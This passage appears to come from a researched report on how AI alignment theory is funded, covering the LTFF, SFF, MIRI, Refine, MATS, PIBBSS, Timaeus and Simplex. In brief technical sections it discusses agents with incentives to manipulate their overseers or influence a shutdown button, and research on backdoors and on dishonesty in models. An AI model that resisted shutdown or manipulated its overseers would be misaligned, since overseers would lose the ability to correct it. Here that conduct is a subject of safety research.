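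Everitt, Carey and their collaborators formed the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose members have mostly held posts at DeepMind and at universities. The 2021 paper drew on the resources of both. Everitt, Legg and Pedro Ortega were at DeepMind, Carey was at Oxford, and Langlois divided his time between DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. The Leverhulme Trust, which had also promised money to Russell, supported the work through its Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and a Canadian government council provided a doctoral scholarship. The acknowledgements include Ramana Kumar, who had worked with Fallenstein on the HOL paper that Open Philanthropy's reviewers admired.

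The group's topics also fit the needs of a company laboratory. Technology firms were concerned with recommendation and fairness, and the same mathematics applied to speculative worries about a system that manipulates its overseers. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) extended the approach to "delicate state", its term for parts of the environment that designers do not want an agent to manipulate. A researcher could publish such work at a main conference and release software for it while still studying the long-term problem.

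### World models and MIRI's questions

Influence diagrams can restate MIRI's shutdown problem compactly. The designers want the agent to have a response incentive on the button, so that its decisions depend on whether someone has pressed it, but no instrumental control incentive, so that it gains nothing by influencing whether the button is pressed. Utility indifference removes the control incentive but gives the agent no reason to maintain equipment that matters only during shutdown, the fault that Soares and colleagues found in the building-site example. Influence diagrams make this fault easier to describe and compare with others, but do not repair it. The 2021 theorems also cover only one decision. MIRI's agent makes one decision before the button press and another after it, so an analyst must fix the later decision in advance to apply the theorems.

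Jonathan Richens and Everitt moved further into MIRI's research area with *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, published in 2024 at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. They proved that an agent that performs close to optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, and that the model is exact if the agent is optimal. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not itself alter the environment.

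The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet, so a perfect agent carries one whenever the chance of rain is above a quarter. An experimenter tells the agent that a roof will cover the street with probability q, and raises q until the agent leaves its umbrella at home. If that happens at q = 0.5, the agent must be treating the chance of rain as 0.5, because half of 0.5 is a quarter. The experimenter can then intervene on other variables. If clearing the clouds changes the switching point but forcing a barometer's needle to "dry" does not, the agent's behaviour reflects that clouds, unlike barometers, cause rain.

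In 2025, Richens, David Abel, Alexis Bellot and Everitt presented *General Agents Contain World Models* at ICML, a conference of similar standing. The paper deals with agents whose actions do change their environment. It proves that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must contain a model that predicts the effects of its actions, and that the model must become more accurate as the agent performs better or handles longer goals. To estimate what the model predicts, an experimenter offers the agent a choice of goals, such as making a lever open a door at most r times in 100 pulls or more than r times. The value of r at which the agent switches from one goal to the other shows roughly how likely it thinks each pull is to work. An agent can achieve one-step goals without such a model.

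These theorems are relevant to agent foundations because they derive something about an agent's internal knowledge from its competence, without assuming a particular design. MIRI had hoped for general results about capable agents, and Everitt and his colleagues obtained some using causal models and decision processes that other disciplines had developed. The guarantees are strongest for agents that perform almost perfectly across a huge range of situations, and real systems may perform much less well.

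Ontology identification, one of the MIRI questions in Fallenstein's 2015 proposal, remains open even for ideal agents. It is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside an agent's model of the world. If programmers tell a system to protect people, for example, something in its model must correspond to "people". The theorems by Richens and his co-authors show that a model exists and how to extract it, but the experimenter chooses the variables or states in advance, and the agent might divide the world in a way that matches none of them. The theorems also keep AIXI's separation between agent and environment, which MIRI's researchers wanted to do without.

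## One-person grants: Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth

John Wentworth has worked as an independent researcher since at least 2019 on a problem close to the one the DeepMind theorems leave open, that of finding "people" inside a machine's model of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, whose *Optimal Predictors* got very mixed reviews from Open Philanthropy's experts in 2016, also worked independently for years on a mathematical theory of learning agents. The LTFF paid both of them personally, and neither needed a thesis, a journal article or an employer's approval to qualify. If academic requirements push theorists to adapt existing mathematics, Kosoy and Wentworth were unusually free to invent their own.

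### How the fund decides

Applicants to the LTFF describe a project, request a sum and supply references if they can. In 2019 the managers entered their votes and suggested amounts in a shared spreadsheet, as one of them explained in an online discussion, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*. Any manager could veto a grant. A manager with a personal connection to an applicant noted it in the spreadsheet, and the others decided whether that manager should withdraw from the vote.

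*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. It accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications and half of those that passed a first screening, both higher than the acceptance rate at a leading philosophy journal. The managers rely mostly on individual judgement. A respondent for the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) guessed that they explicitly estimated costs and benefits for 5 to 20 per cent of grants.

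Fund managers publish first-person explanations of many of their grants. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, Adam Gleave wrote that he set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. He still supported giving Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year of independent research, including work on a formal definition of goal-directedness. Shimi had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, about an hour a week of mentoring from Evan Hubinger of MIRI, and plans to find a job at an organisation. Another manager, considering a third grant to a forecasting researcher, worried that people who work alone for years may lose touch with what their field needs, get little feedback and find few readers. To address this, the manager suggested posting more unfinished work online.

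In the same round the fund gave $250,000 for one person's doctorate and $35,000 to Wentworth, so it had no objection to universities. But Gleave was often reluctant to fund doctorates, because strong candidates can usually find money elsewhere and those who apply to the fund have disproportionately been rejected elsewhere. The recipient of the $250,000 was ineligible for most other funding. Independent theorists have far fewer places to apply, so a small grant to one of them is more likely to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen.

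### Wentworth's natural abstractions

The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) gave Wentworth $30,000 in November 2019 to build a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of their environment. It gave him another $35,000 in April 2021 for tools to test what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the concepts people use, such as "tree", pick out features of the world so useful for prediction that almost any capable learner would find them too. Hubinger, who wrote the fund's report on the second grant, was also drawn to Wentworth's suggestion that if human values depend on such concepts, a trained system might acquire them without special effort and turn out aligned "by default".

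Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later gave the idea a mathematical form, the natural latent. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that explains what they do observe. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and someone tosses it 2,000 times. Let X₁ be the results of the first 1,000 tosses, X₂ the results of the rest, and Λ the type of coin. Λ is a natural latent because it meets two conditions, the second of them very nearly:

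- Mediation: to someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- Redundancy: either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to work out Λ.

Now suppose a machine explains the same tosses with some internal variable M of its own, and that M satisfies mediation. Then M must contain the answer to which type of coin it is. By redundancy, Λ can be calculated from X₁ and also from X₂. Given M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ must be independent of itself. Only a constant has that property, which means that M leaves nothing about Λ undecided. If the conditions hold only approximately, the result degrades gently:

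H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

Here H(Λ | M) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains once M is known, and I(X₁; X₂ | M) is the information the two halves still share once M is known. If I(X₁; X₂ | M) is 0.01 bits and each half of the tosses leaves 0.02 bits of uncertainty about the coin, then M leaves at most 0.05 bits. If M also satisfies redundancy, the same argument works in reverse, and each variable can be translated into the other.

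A person could therefore hope to find a concept inside a machine that was never taught it, if the concept is a natural latent, but many useful concepts may not be. For example, two faulty smoke alarms that agree nine times in ten have a common cause, the presence or absence of smoke, but redundancy fails because neither alarm alone is enough to determine whether there is smoke. The theorem also assumes that the person and the machine make the same predictions about the same observations, divided up in the same way.

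Both conditions have precedents in information theory. In the 1970s Peter Gács and János Körner studied the information one can extract from either of two variables, and Aaron Wyner studied the least information that makes two variables independent. Wentworth required both conditions at once and treated the result as a claim about translation between minds. His formalism is new, but it uses standard tools, and an information theorist could check the argument above in minutes.

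Whether the concepts that matter for alignment behave like the coin is an empirical question and much harder to check. Hubinger thought the hypothesis was well worth testing but did not expect Wentworth's analysis to change his mind much about alignment by default. He also cited the enthusiasm of two MIRI theorists, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, which was a good reference for Wentworth as a researcher but did not test the hypothesis.

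### Kosoy's learning theory

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Kosoy $100,000 in November 2020, about a fifth of that round's total, according to its *November 2020* (2020) report. The grant was for her learning-theoretic agenda, which she had already published. The agenda starts from learning theory, an established field in which researchers prove how fast an algorithm can improve with experience. One of their standard measures is regret, the difference between the reward a learner collects and the reward it would have collected by following the best policy from the start. If regret after T steps is about √T, a learner has lost about 100 points after 10,000 steps, or 0.01 points per step, and this average keeps falling as T grows.

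Proofs of this kind usually need assumptions that would not hold for a general-purpose AI system. One common assumption is that no mistake is fatal. If one of two doors destroys the learner and the learner has no way to tell which beforehand, no algorithm can guarantee low regret. Another assumption is that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses, which is doubtful when the environment includes other agents as complicated as the learner (the "grain of truth" problem).

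Kosoy wants to extend learning theory to agents that face these conditions, and then to prove that a method of aligning them works under clearly stated assumptions. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* lists her group's main topics. One is how learners can exploit the way regularities in the world are built from simpler ones, which might help explain why deep learning works. Another is agents that reason about their own thinking. She hopes the theory of such agents will cover both fatal mistakes and the uncertainty about unproved mathematics that logical induction addresses. The last topic is how several agents behave together.

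Her best-known formalism, infra-Bayesianism, addresses the assumption about hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can instead be a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis "the signal is always 0 on even-numbered days" is the set of all distributions in which that is true, whatever happens on odd days. A learner can discover this rule and benefit from it even if a much cleverer rival controls the signal on odd days.

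The agent then picks the policy π with the best worst case:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all P in C, of E[U | P, π]

where U is utility. Imagine a courier who can cross a bridge in 30 minutes if it is open, loses an hour if it is closed, or can take a ring road that always takes 50 minutes. If the courier knows only that the chance of closure is between 10 and 50 per cent, the bridge takes 60 minutes on average in the worst case, and the ring road is the better choice. If experience narrows the range to between 10 and 30 per cent, the worst average falls to 48 minutes and the courier should take the bridge. A Bayesian who had settled on 20 per cent from the beginning would have expected 42 minutes and used the bridge all along, which is better if the figure is right and may be worse if it is not.

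Economists have used this decision rule since Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it from axioms in 1989. Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel added an account of learning. When the agent observes something, their rule updates each distribution in the set and also keeps track of how probable that distribution made the observation, and of what the agent stood to gain if it had observed something else. An agent that only updates each distribution separately and then looks for the worst one can drop a plan it was right to adopt, because the distribution that looks worst after an observation may not be the one that was worst for the plan as a whole.

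Infra-Bayesianism thus extends two academic literatures, and Kosoy has taken it closer to academia. In April 2025 she released a paper applying it to decision-estimation theory, in which learning theorists bound regret by comparing how much reward a learner's actions give up with how much information they reveal. She is now also a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, in the group of the learning theorist Shay Moran, and describes her doctoral research and her earlier programme as "one and the same". She evidently did not have to change her mathematics to pursue the degree. The subjects of Wentworth's two grants are also similar enough to suggest continuity in his work. The fund seems to have paid for programmes that both theorists had already chosen.

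### References, readers and renewals

Oliver Habryka, the manager who recommended Kosoy's grant, wrote that he had not had a chance to fully understand her agenda. He relied on strongly positive references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and some independent researchers. Nearly all of them thought her approach was worth pursuing, though not all thought it was the most promising one. Habryka was more excited about this grant than any other in the round. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had been much less enthusiastic about her earlier paper. The two groups were judging different work, four years apart, so either could have been right. But an independent theorist has a better chance with a funder that consults other alignment theorists.

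Hubinger gave a more principled reason for funding people whose work a manager might not find compelling. He wanted researchers with a good record to have "a sort of tenure", so that they felt free to pursue ideas that excited them even if nobody else shared their excitement. Wentworth's grant was an easy case, since Hubinger liked the project anyway and four of the fund's six managers gave it the highest possible score. A grant of $3,273 in the same round was a slightly harder case. It funded a demonstration of a cautious learning agent designed by Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford. Hubinger doubted that the design's guarantees would hold in deep learning but supported the project, partly because of Cohen's record. The tenure is informal, however, and recipients have to apply again when the money runs out.

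Hubinger thought MIRI researchers were good judges of agent foundations, which was reasonable because few others knew the subject well. He worked at MIRI himself, as did Garrabrant and Demski. People who have chosen a field can tell which of its members are productive, but it is hard for them to notice if the whole field is a mistake.

Independent theorists also depend on their readers. In the 2019 discussion, someone outside the fund complained that few of its recent grantees had any online presence, and listed people they would like to fund because of their posts on the forum LessWrong, with Wentworth first. Someone replying for the fund said they were also most excited about people who took part in alignment discussions online, but that few of them applied. The fund made its first grant to Wentworth in its next round. It had turned down another participant in the discussion, who by their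 own account had put little effort into the application, had no references, and had published nothing online until two months earlier.

A post can therefore serve some of the purposes of a publication, and it takes the author less time. Readers can vote for it within hours, without first checking a proof. This rewards theorists who explain their ideas well and respond to criticism, and it puts less pressure on them to cite earlier academic work or use familiar definitions. Since most readers already care about alignment, an author also does not have to make a result interesting to economists or statisticians.

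### MIRI parts with its theorists

MIRI had employed the largest group of theorists working on agent foundations. It turned to policy and public communication in 2024, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes its technical research programmes as continuing. Two months later MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that such research would produce significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as a separate group that used MIRI's legal status but raised its own money. They concluded that parting "made the most sense", but did not explain why they rejected the second option, which would have required little of MIRI.

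At the end of 2024, MIRI held just over two years of reserves, more than it had usually held when it asked donors for money, so it did not need the money it saved by no longer funding invented formalisms (MIRI 2024). Its leaders stopped the funding because they had changed their minds about how much time was available. This reason differed from the doubts that Open Philanthropy's advisors had in 2016. One reader commenting on MIRI's announcement found the decision odd, because MIRI wanted a long pause in AI development and a pause is useful only if somebody uses the time to solve the problem. The reader also asked, "Do we know how Garrabrant, Demski, et al. are going to eat??"

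In August 2024 Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that discussions about the team's future, followed by grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time since January. He opened an account on Patreon, a site where supporters pay monthly, and said he would much rather take money directly from people who valued his work than keep justifying it to grantmakers. By the end of the year Patreon was bringing in about $2,000 a month. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises wealthy donors, had given him $10,000 in advance and then declined his application. The LTFF had not given him a definite answer.

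A private donor then agreed to give Demski $100,000. Arranging the transfer took about six months and required lawyers, and the money eventually went through the crowdfunding site Manifund. In his proposal there, *Understanding Trust*, he asked for $144,000 a year, with $124,800 for salary and $19,200 for health insurance. The salary is $60 an hour, and he believed he could earn at least $100 elsewhere, so he was not continuing with the subject for the money. He supported his case with 12 peer-reviewed papers, 294 citations and 217 posts on LessWrong, where readers' votes had ranked him 17th among all users.

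The subject was tiling, or how an agent can trust its successors. MIRI had worked on it for a decade, and Demski knew of nobody else from that effort who was still doing so. His plans start from MIRI's logical induction and combine it with Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism and Berkeley's assistance games, which he wants to extend to people who are unsure of their own values. He promised his private donors no particular result. He gave a 75 per cent chance that he would spend at least 60 per cent of the year on tiling, and the same chance that he would spend at least 30 per cent applying what he knew to language models.

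### Paying for agent foundations in 2025 and 2026

Much of the money for such theorists now comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the SFF. Twelve evaluators took part in its 2025 round. Each of them stated how much good additional money would do at each applicant, Tallinn stated how far he wished to rely on each evaluator, and software turned the answers into proposed grants that he could adjust. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists these awards to theorists and to groups working on agent foundations:

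| Recipient | Recommended | Already awarded in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | $20,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 | $200,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two awards) | $244,000 | $20,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | $130,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 | $210,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (Kosoy's group) | $140,000 | $50,000 |

The awards total about $1.67 million, or 5 per cent of the round. Wentworth's is more than seven times what the LTFF gave him in 2021. The first recipient is the research programme of Sam Eisenstat, a former MIRI employee, and MIRI was to receive half of that award on the programme's behalf. Soares and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, were among the evaluators. The published figures combine the evaluators' views, so one cannot tell from them whether Soares's pessimism about agent foundations extended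 to these applicants.

Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025) that he had spent well over the required hours but still didn't have time to seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he had to rely substantially on rules of thumb. That helps theorists with a reputation and is likely to hurt those with an unfamiliar formalism and no admirers, as a hurried hiring committee might.

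Kosoy has drawn on a wider range of funders than most. Her laboratory, consisting of her and Appel, spent about $400,000 in one year. The money came from the SFF, the LTFF, MIRI, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and a pool of small donors who drew lots to decide which of them would allocate it. MIRI and the LTFF paid her personally. But these sources are not entirely separate, since the LTFF has applied to the SFF for money. Kosoy also sought funds on Manifund to hire a third researcher but raised nothing.

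MIRI, meanwhile, has found substantial support for its new work. According to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019 raised $3,409,437, including $1,802,437 from individual donors. The remaining $1,607,000 is exactly the sum that the SFF recommended for MIRI, so in 2025 Tallinn's process recommended almost equal sums for MIRI's campaign and the theorists in the table. The total fell well short of MIRI's $6 million target, but with further large gifts MIRI roughly tripled its reserves.

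By the time he wrote *Understanding Trust project update* in January 2026, Demski had secured money for 2025 and 2026 and was already asking for donations for 2027. He had taught four students, two of whom became co-authors, and produced two papers for ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. The first paper assumes that an agent modifies itself only through special actions with known effects. The second drops that assumption and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. He placed most of his hope for the next stage in Eisenstat's theory of concepts, which addresses similar questions to Wentworth's.

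## Programmes built to widen the range of approaches: Refine, PIBBSS and MATS

The LTFF paid Adam Shimi for a year of independent research in 2021. In 2022, while leading a team at Conjecture, an alignment company in London, he designed a three-month programme called Refine to give the field many more theorists like Kosoy and Wentworth, with agendas of their own. Of two other young programmes, MATS placed newcomers with established alignment researchers, while PIBBSS recruited researchers from other sciences, who already had formalisms. Comparing the three gives a rough idea of whether funders can get new kinds of theory by changing whom they train and how.

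### How mentors pass on a way of seeing

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi argued that too few people in conceptual research were trying approaches very different from the existing ones. By conceptual research he meant work that proposes solutions or clarifies the main ideas, as opposed to experiments. He blamed the way people entered the field, because almost every route relied on mentoring by current researchers. Students therefore absorbed their mentors' techniques and also their "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of. In Shimi's view, Wentworth approached alignment like a statistical physicist and Christiano like a theoretical computer scientist, and a student of either would find it hard to see the problem in a third way.

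He also thought newcomers were wrong about what they needed. Many believed they had to read all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Those who started alone also got almost no feedback. Even established researchers received little on the Alignment Forum, where most of this work appears.

Shimi's argument about mentors applies to formalisms, since a student who learns to state problems in one mathematical language will tend to keep using it. But he aimed his remedy more at ideas than at mathematics. He wrote that much good conceptual work uses only basic mathematics, and he admired researchers who did not take refuge in premature formalisation. A programme based on those principles could easily produce new ways of thinking about alignment without producing a new formalism.

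### Twelve weeks at Refine

The LTFF funded Refine, and Conjecture ran it from August to October 2022, first in France and then in London. Participants received travel, housing and a stipend of roughly $3,000 a month after tax. They did not have to work on Conjecture's own research.

Shimi looked first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for an understanding of alignment. Experience in the field could count against an applicant if it came with fixed assumptions. He chose Paul Bricman, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Chin Ze Shen. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment at length on their own, and one was relatively new to it.

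Before the programme began, the group read essays by five alignment researchers with different views of the problem, including Christiano, Soares and Wentworth. The first week covered the history and philosophy of science and looked at how mistaken theories have led to progress. The second covered what researchers can know about alignment before advanced systems exist.

For the remaining ten weeks, participants repeatedly brought ideas to Shimi, and they discussed each idea's assumptions, its limits and whatever was interesting about its mistakes. If they saw no good way to extend the idea, the participant wrote it up and started on another. Otherwise the participant pursued the questions the discussion had raised. Shimi acted as what he called a generalist mentor, someone who could find value and faults in almost any approach without steering people towards his own topic.

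Shimi planned to help participants find grants or jobs at the end of the programme. Kosoy, Wentworth, Hubinger, Ramana Kumar and Steve Byrnes had agreed to judge the work of at least some of them. All five were established researchers with their own agendas, so a participant with a very strange idea still had to make it appeal to them. Shimi had few alternatives, because hardly anyone else could have assessed the work.

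### None out of five

Shimi published his assessment that November, in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help build the field, and one felt they needed to study more before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored the programme zero out of five against his original target and announced that he planned no second cohort.

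The participants had written about 25 posts. The posts listed in the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* include Bricman's proposal for tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones, Chin's suggestion that AI safety be treated like safety in other branches of engineering, and Gietelink Oldenziel's "All the posts I will never write". Several alignment researchers told Shimi that the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem, though he also received negative feedback. In an exit survey, all five participants said that Refine had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Their answers are the only evidence for that comparison, and they had just been paid to attend for three months.

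Shimi blamed himself for not optimising hard enough. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so he had little chance of attracting linguists or sociologists. He thought he should have insisted more on applicants who wanted to start at once, could cope with the hardships of independent research, had their own ideas and learned from mistakes. Most participants did well on these criteria, but each had at least one to improve. He also wished he had begun with a quick survey of the field and exercises in finding holes in existing models of alignment. Much of the teaching had instead concerned two of his own concepts. Refine therefore partly reproduced the problem it was meant to solve, because it replaced several specialists' assumptions with those of one generalist.

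By then he had also come to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it left the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He preferred to work on that question himself, and thought others, particularly MATS, were better at running programmes.

A score of zero is weak evidence about the programme's design. If every participant had a 10 per cent chance of founding a lasting approach, a group of five would still have a 59 per cent chance of producing none. Shimi also made his judgement within weeks, whereas Kosoy's and Wentworth's research programmes took years to develop.

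Three of the five went on to different kinds of work. Bergal and colleagues record that the LTFF gave Bricman $50,182 in November 2022 for a year's project on debate between language models, which was already an established idea in alignment. In February 2023 the fund gave Leake $30,000 for six months of work on formal alignment and agent foundations. Gietelink Oldenziel helped to found Timaeus, an organisation built around a mathematical theory that few alignment researchers had used.

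### Apprentices at MATS

MATS began under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, and its initials originally stood for Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars. In June 2022 the LTFF gave it $316,000 for an eight-week programme. The mentors at the time of the grant were Stuart Armstrong, Beth Barnes, Leo Gao, Alex Gray, Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Mark Xu. By mid-2023 the programme had 15 mentors.

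Shimi called this model an accelerated PhD. One participant in the 2021–22 pilot remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds, which put more weight on apprenticeship. A reader of Shimi's post-mortem wrote that MATS seemed to favour people with earlier work or connections in AI safety. Selecting for these is a sensible way to find capable researchers, but it makes the intake more uniform.

The LTFF's records give some idea of what participants did next. Between September 2022 and April 2023, the fund made seven grants whose descriptions mention continuing after MATS or extending a stay there.

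| Recipient | Work | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Kaarel Hänni and three others | Finding signs of dishonesty inside language models | $167,480 |
| David Udell | Conceptual research and explanation of alignment ideas | $100,000 |
| Nicky Pochinkov | Theoretical research on how machine learning models work | $50,000 |
| Anonymous | Alignment and interpretability | $48,000 |
| Jeremy Gillen | Alignment in reinforcement learners that use a model of the world | $40,000 |
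| Quentin Feuillade-Montixi | "Cyborgism", under two named mentors | $32,000 |
| Matt MacDermott | Agent foundations | $24,000 |

Udell's, Pochinkov's and MacDermott's projects are described as conceptual or theoretical. They account for 38 per cent of the $461,480, while agent foundations alone received about 5 per cent. These figures leave out everyone who found a job, joined a laboratory or applied elsewhere, so they do not show what share of MATS places went to theory. When a reader asked in 2022 how many conceptual researchers such programmes had produced, Shimi knew of no statistics but guessed that the MATS organisers might have some.

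The fund manager who described the MATS grant observed that many participants later worked independently or stayed with the same mentor. This fits Shimi's claim that apprenticeship enlarges existing agendas, but it doesn't show that mentors changed anyone's taste. Someone who stays with Wentworth after eight weeks may well have applied because of his essays. In July 2022, for example, the LTFF gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before she joined MATS, so she was already preparing to use an invented formalism when she arrived. Apprenticeship can spread invented formalisms as readily as borrowed ones if a mentor uses them.

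Funders liked the MATS model. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture $457,380 in October 2022 to help run MATS in London. Refine's only cohort was finishing that month, as Conjecture was becoming a host for the approach Refine was meant to complement. Shimi did not mention money among his reasons for ending Refine.

### Outsiders at PIBBSS

PIBBSS stood for Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems, and the organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. Its fellowship brings in researchers who study intelligence in other fields, such as physics, biology and the social sciences. They may know little about alignment, but they have often spent years learning a formalism that alignment researchers do not use.

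According to Shimi, PIBBSS started from what current alignment researchers thought they could learn from other disciplines, then looked for people who might provide it. This gave outsiders a way into the field but left insiders some say over which outsiders were relevant. He also observed that PIBBSS struggled with the fields furthest from alignment, including the social sciences. A sociologist may have no equations to offer, whereas a physicist's equations for systems with many interacting parts can apply to a neural network with little change.

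The LTFF gave PIBBSS $180,200 in June 2022 to take more fellows than planned and hold a residency. In March 2023 the fund gave it another $100,000 for six additional fellows, or about $16,700 each. That was less than half the average LTFF grant in those months, and a university had already paid for each fellow's training.

### Singular learning theory at Timaeus

Sumio Watanabe founded singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. Classical statistics usually assumes that each setting of a model's parameters gives different predictions. Neural networks violate this assumption, because one can often change many of a network's weights together without changing what it does. Watanabe used algebraic geometry to work out how such models learn.

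The main quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures the effective complexity of a trained model near a particular solution. Take all the nearby weights whose loss, or average error, exceeds the solution's by no more than a small amount ε, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks roughly in proportion to a power of ε:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the acceptable range has a width of 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, λ is 1/4. If ε becomes 10,000 times smaller, the first range becomes 100 times narrower and the second only 10 times narrower. The second solution is simpler in the sense that it tolerates larger errors in its weight. A classical model with d parameters has λ = d/2, but λ is usually much lower for a neural network because many of its weights are redundant.

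Bayesian learners trade this complexity against accuracy. Given n training examples, they favour the solution with the lower value of approximately

n·L + λ·log n

where L is the loss per example. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while another has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 examples the simpler solution scores about 1,192 and the more accurate one about 1,461, so the learner prefers the simpler one. At around 43,000 examples the preference reverses. Researchers call this sudden change a Bayesian phase transition.

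Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed using the theory for alignment. If a network acquires its abilities in such transitions, researchers might find each ability as it forms. Gietelink Oldenziel and Jesse Hoogland, who had worked under Hubinger at MATS, introduced the idea to alignment researchers in a series of online essays. In February 2023 the LTFF gave Liam Carroll $8,000 to explain the theory to computer scientists. About 40 people attended a meeting on the subject that summer, and 140 followed it online.

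Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and Stan van Wingerden then formed Timaeus to pursue Murfet's agenda, which they called developmental interpretability. They sought money on Manifund to find out in six months whether the agenda was viable, and raised $142,000. According to Timaeus, Hubinger, who had been Hoogland's mentor at MATS, was one of the leading backers. He also became an adviser. Hubinger's support for a formalism outside his own work suggests that apprenticeship need not confine people to their mentors' agendas.

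A critic commenting on the launch asked whether anyone had established that phase transitions occur in networks larger than toy models. A member of the Timaeus group agreed that nobody had yet done so for Bayesian phase transitions. Real networks are trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, rather than by Bayesian updating, and the connection between the two is not obvious. The group had evidence of a connection in one toy model and expected to find more.

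The results weakened the original hypothesis, but the coefficient remained useful as a measuring tool. Timaeus' 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, reported that larger models did not have the sharp transitions seen in small ones. They did go through distinct stages, however, and the coefficient sometimes changed substantially while the loss hardly changed.

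In one of its main experiments, the group trained a 3-million-parameter transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. They studied its attention heads, components that select which earlier words to use when predicting the next one. By varying only one head's weights, they could estimate that head's coefficient at many points in training. They could also measure the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code, to see what a head specialised in. The heads became less alike, and some that copied repeated patterns were partly specialised for code. On a given type of data, each head's coefficient rose and then fell. In *38.2*, an episode of his podcast, Filan (2024) interviewed Hoogland about using these estimates to find a previously unknown circuit in the network. The work appeared at ICLR in 2025.

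Adam Gleave, by then an informal adviser to Timaeus, praised the team's execution but had not studied the theory closely enough to judge it. He remained sceptical of this type of approach because several elegant approximations of neural networks had explained little. He expected the team to change direction if the theory failed.

Money did affect which applications the team pursued. The 2024 proposal requested $670,000 for projects on hidden "backdoors" in models, attacks on chatbots and other immediate safety concerns, but it raised only $80,680. Hoogland wrote that the shortfall, together with new research opportunities, had led the team to concentrate on one project, new tests of how models reach their answers. The team never built its planned backdoor detector and dropped the project on chatbot attacks. It kept the same theory throughout, so in this case funding influenced only what the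 formalism was used for.

Larger grants soon followed. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists $1,557,000 from Open Philanthropy in January 2025. Another paper, *Patterning*, appeared at ICML in 2026. By August that year, Timaeus had merged into Resolution, a new non-profit that combines theory with automated research. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reports that Resolution had raised $160 million from Coefficient Giving and was approaching 30 staff.

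Resolution plans a portfolio of theoretical and experimental projects, and accepts that all of them could fail. It has also brought in agent foundations theorists. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes plans to build on Demski's research on trust, partly in the hope that AI can speed up that research. Its author thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority.

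### Computational mechanics at Simplex

James Crutchfield and other physicists developed computational mechanics from the 1980s onward to describe hidden structure in sequences of observations. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist trained in Crutchfield's group, founded Simplex to apply it to neural networks.

Imagine a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays where it is with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other states with probability 0.05. It then prints a letter, which matches its new state 85 per cent of the time and is each of the other two letters 7.5 per cent of the time. An observer who knows these rules but starts with no idea of the state updates as follows:

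| Letters seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
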